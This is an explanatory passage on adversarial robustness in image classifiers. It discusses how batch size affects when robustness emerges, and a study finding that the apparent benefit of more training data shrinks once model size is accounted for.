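Humayun and colleagues found that raising the batch size from 64 to 512 made robustness appear earlier in the ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. They think this is because averaging gradients over more images reduces their random variation, which lets region migration start sooner. Power and colleagues had found that some noise, including the noise from small batches, helped networks generalise on the permutation table. The two findings are compatible, since the first concerns when robustness appears and the second how much data networks need to generalise, but they make it doubtful that less noise is always better.

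The unit of time matters even more when comparing batch sizes, because a step with a batch of 512 processes eight times as many images as a step with a batch of 64. If robustness appeared at step 10,000 with the small batch and at step 5,000 with the large one, the large-batch network would have processed four times as many images to reach it. The larger batch would save computation only if it cut the number of steps by more than a factor of eight.

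### Data and robustness in finished networks

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, used much larger datasets to test whether more data makes ordinary networks more robust by the end of training. They compared 36 finished image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. For each model, they measured the share of correctly classified images that it got wrong once the images were altered. On average, this share fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data.

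Most of that improvement may be due to model size, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data lowered the failure rate by 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in model size. Accounting for model size reduces the estimated benefit of data over the whole range of dataset sizes from about 13 points to 2.

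The quality of the data also seems to matter. The largest version of DINOv2 was the most robust model, with a failure rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images nearly matched it. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, however, those trained on more images were almost always more robust. This is better evidence that more data helps, because the models are the same size.

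The changes to the images were mostly visible ones, such as shifts in colour, geometric masks and artistic renderings. None of them used the model's gradients or stayed within a small radius ε. A model can learn to recognise a fox behind a mask and still fail when PGD changes each pixel slightly, so we can't tell from these results whether more data would raise the final robustness that Humayun and colleagues measured. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.
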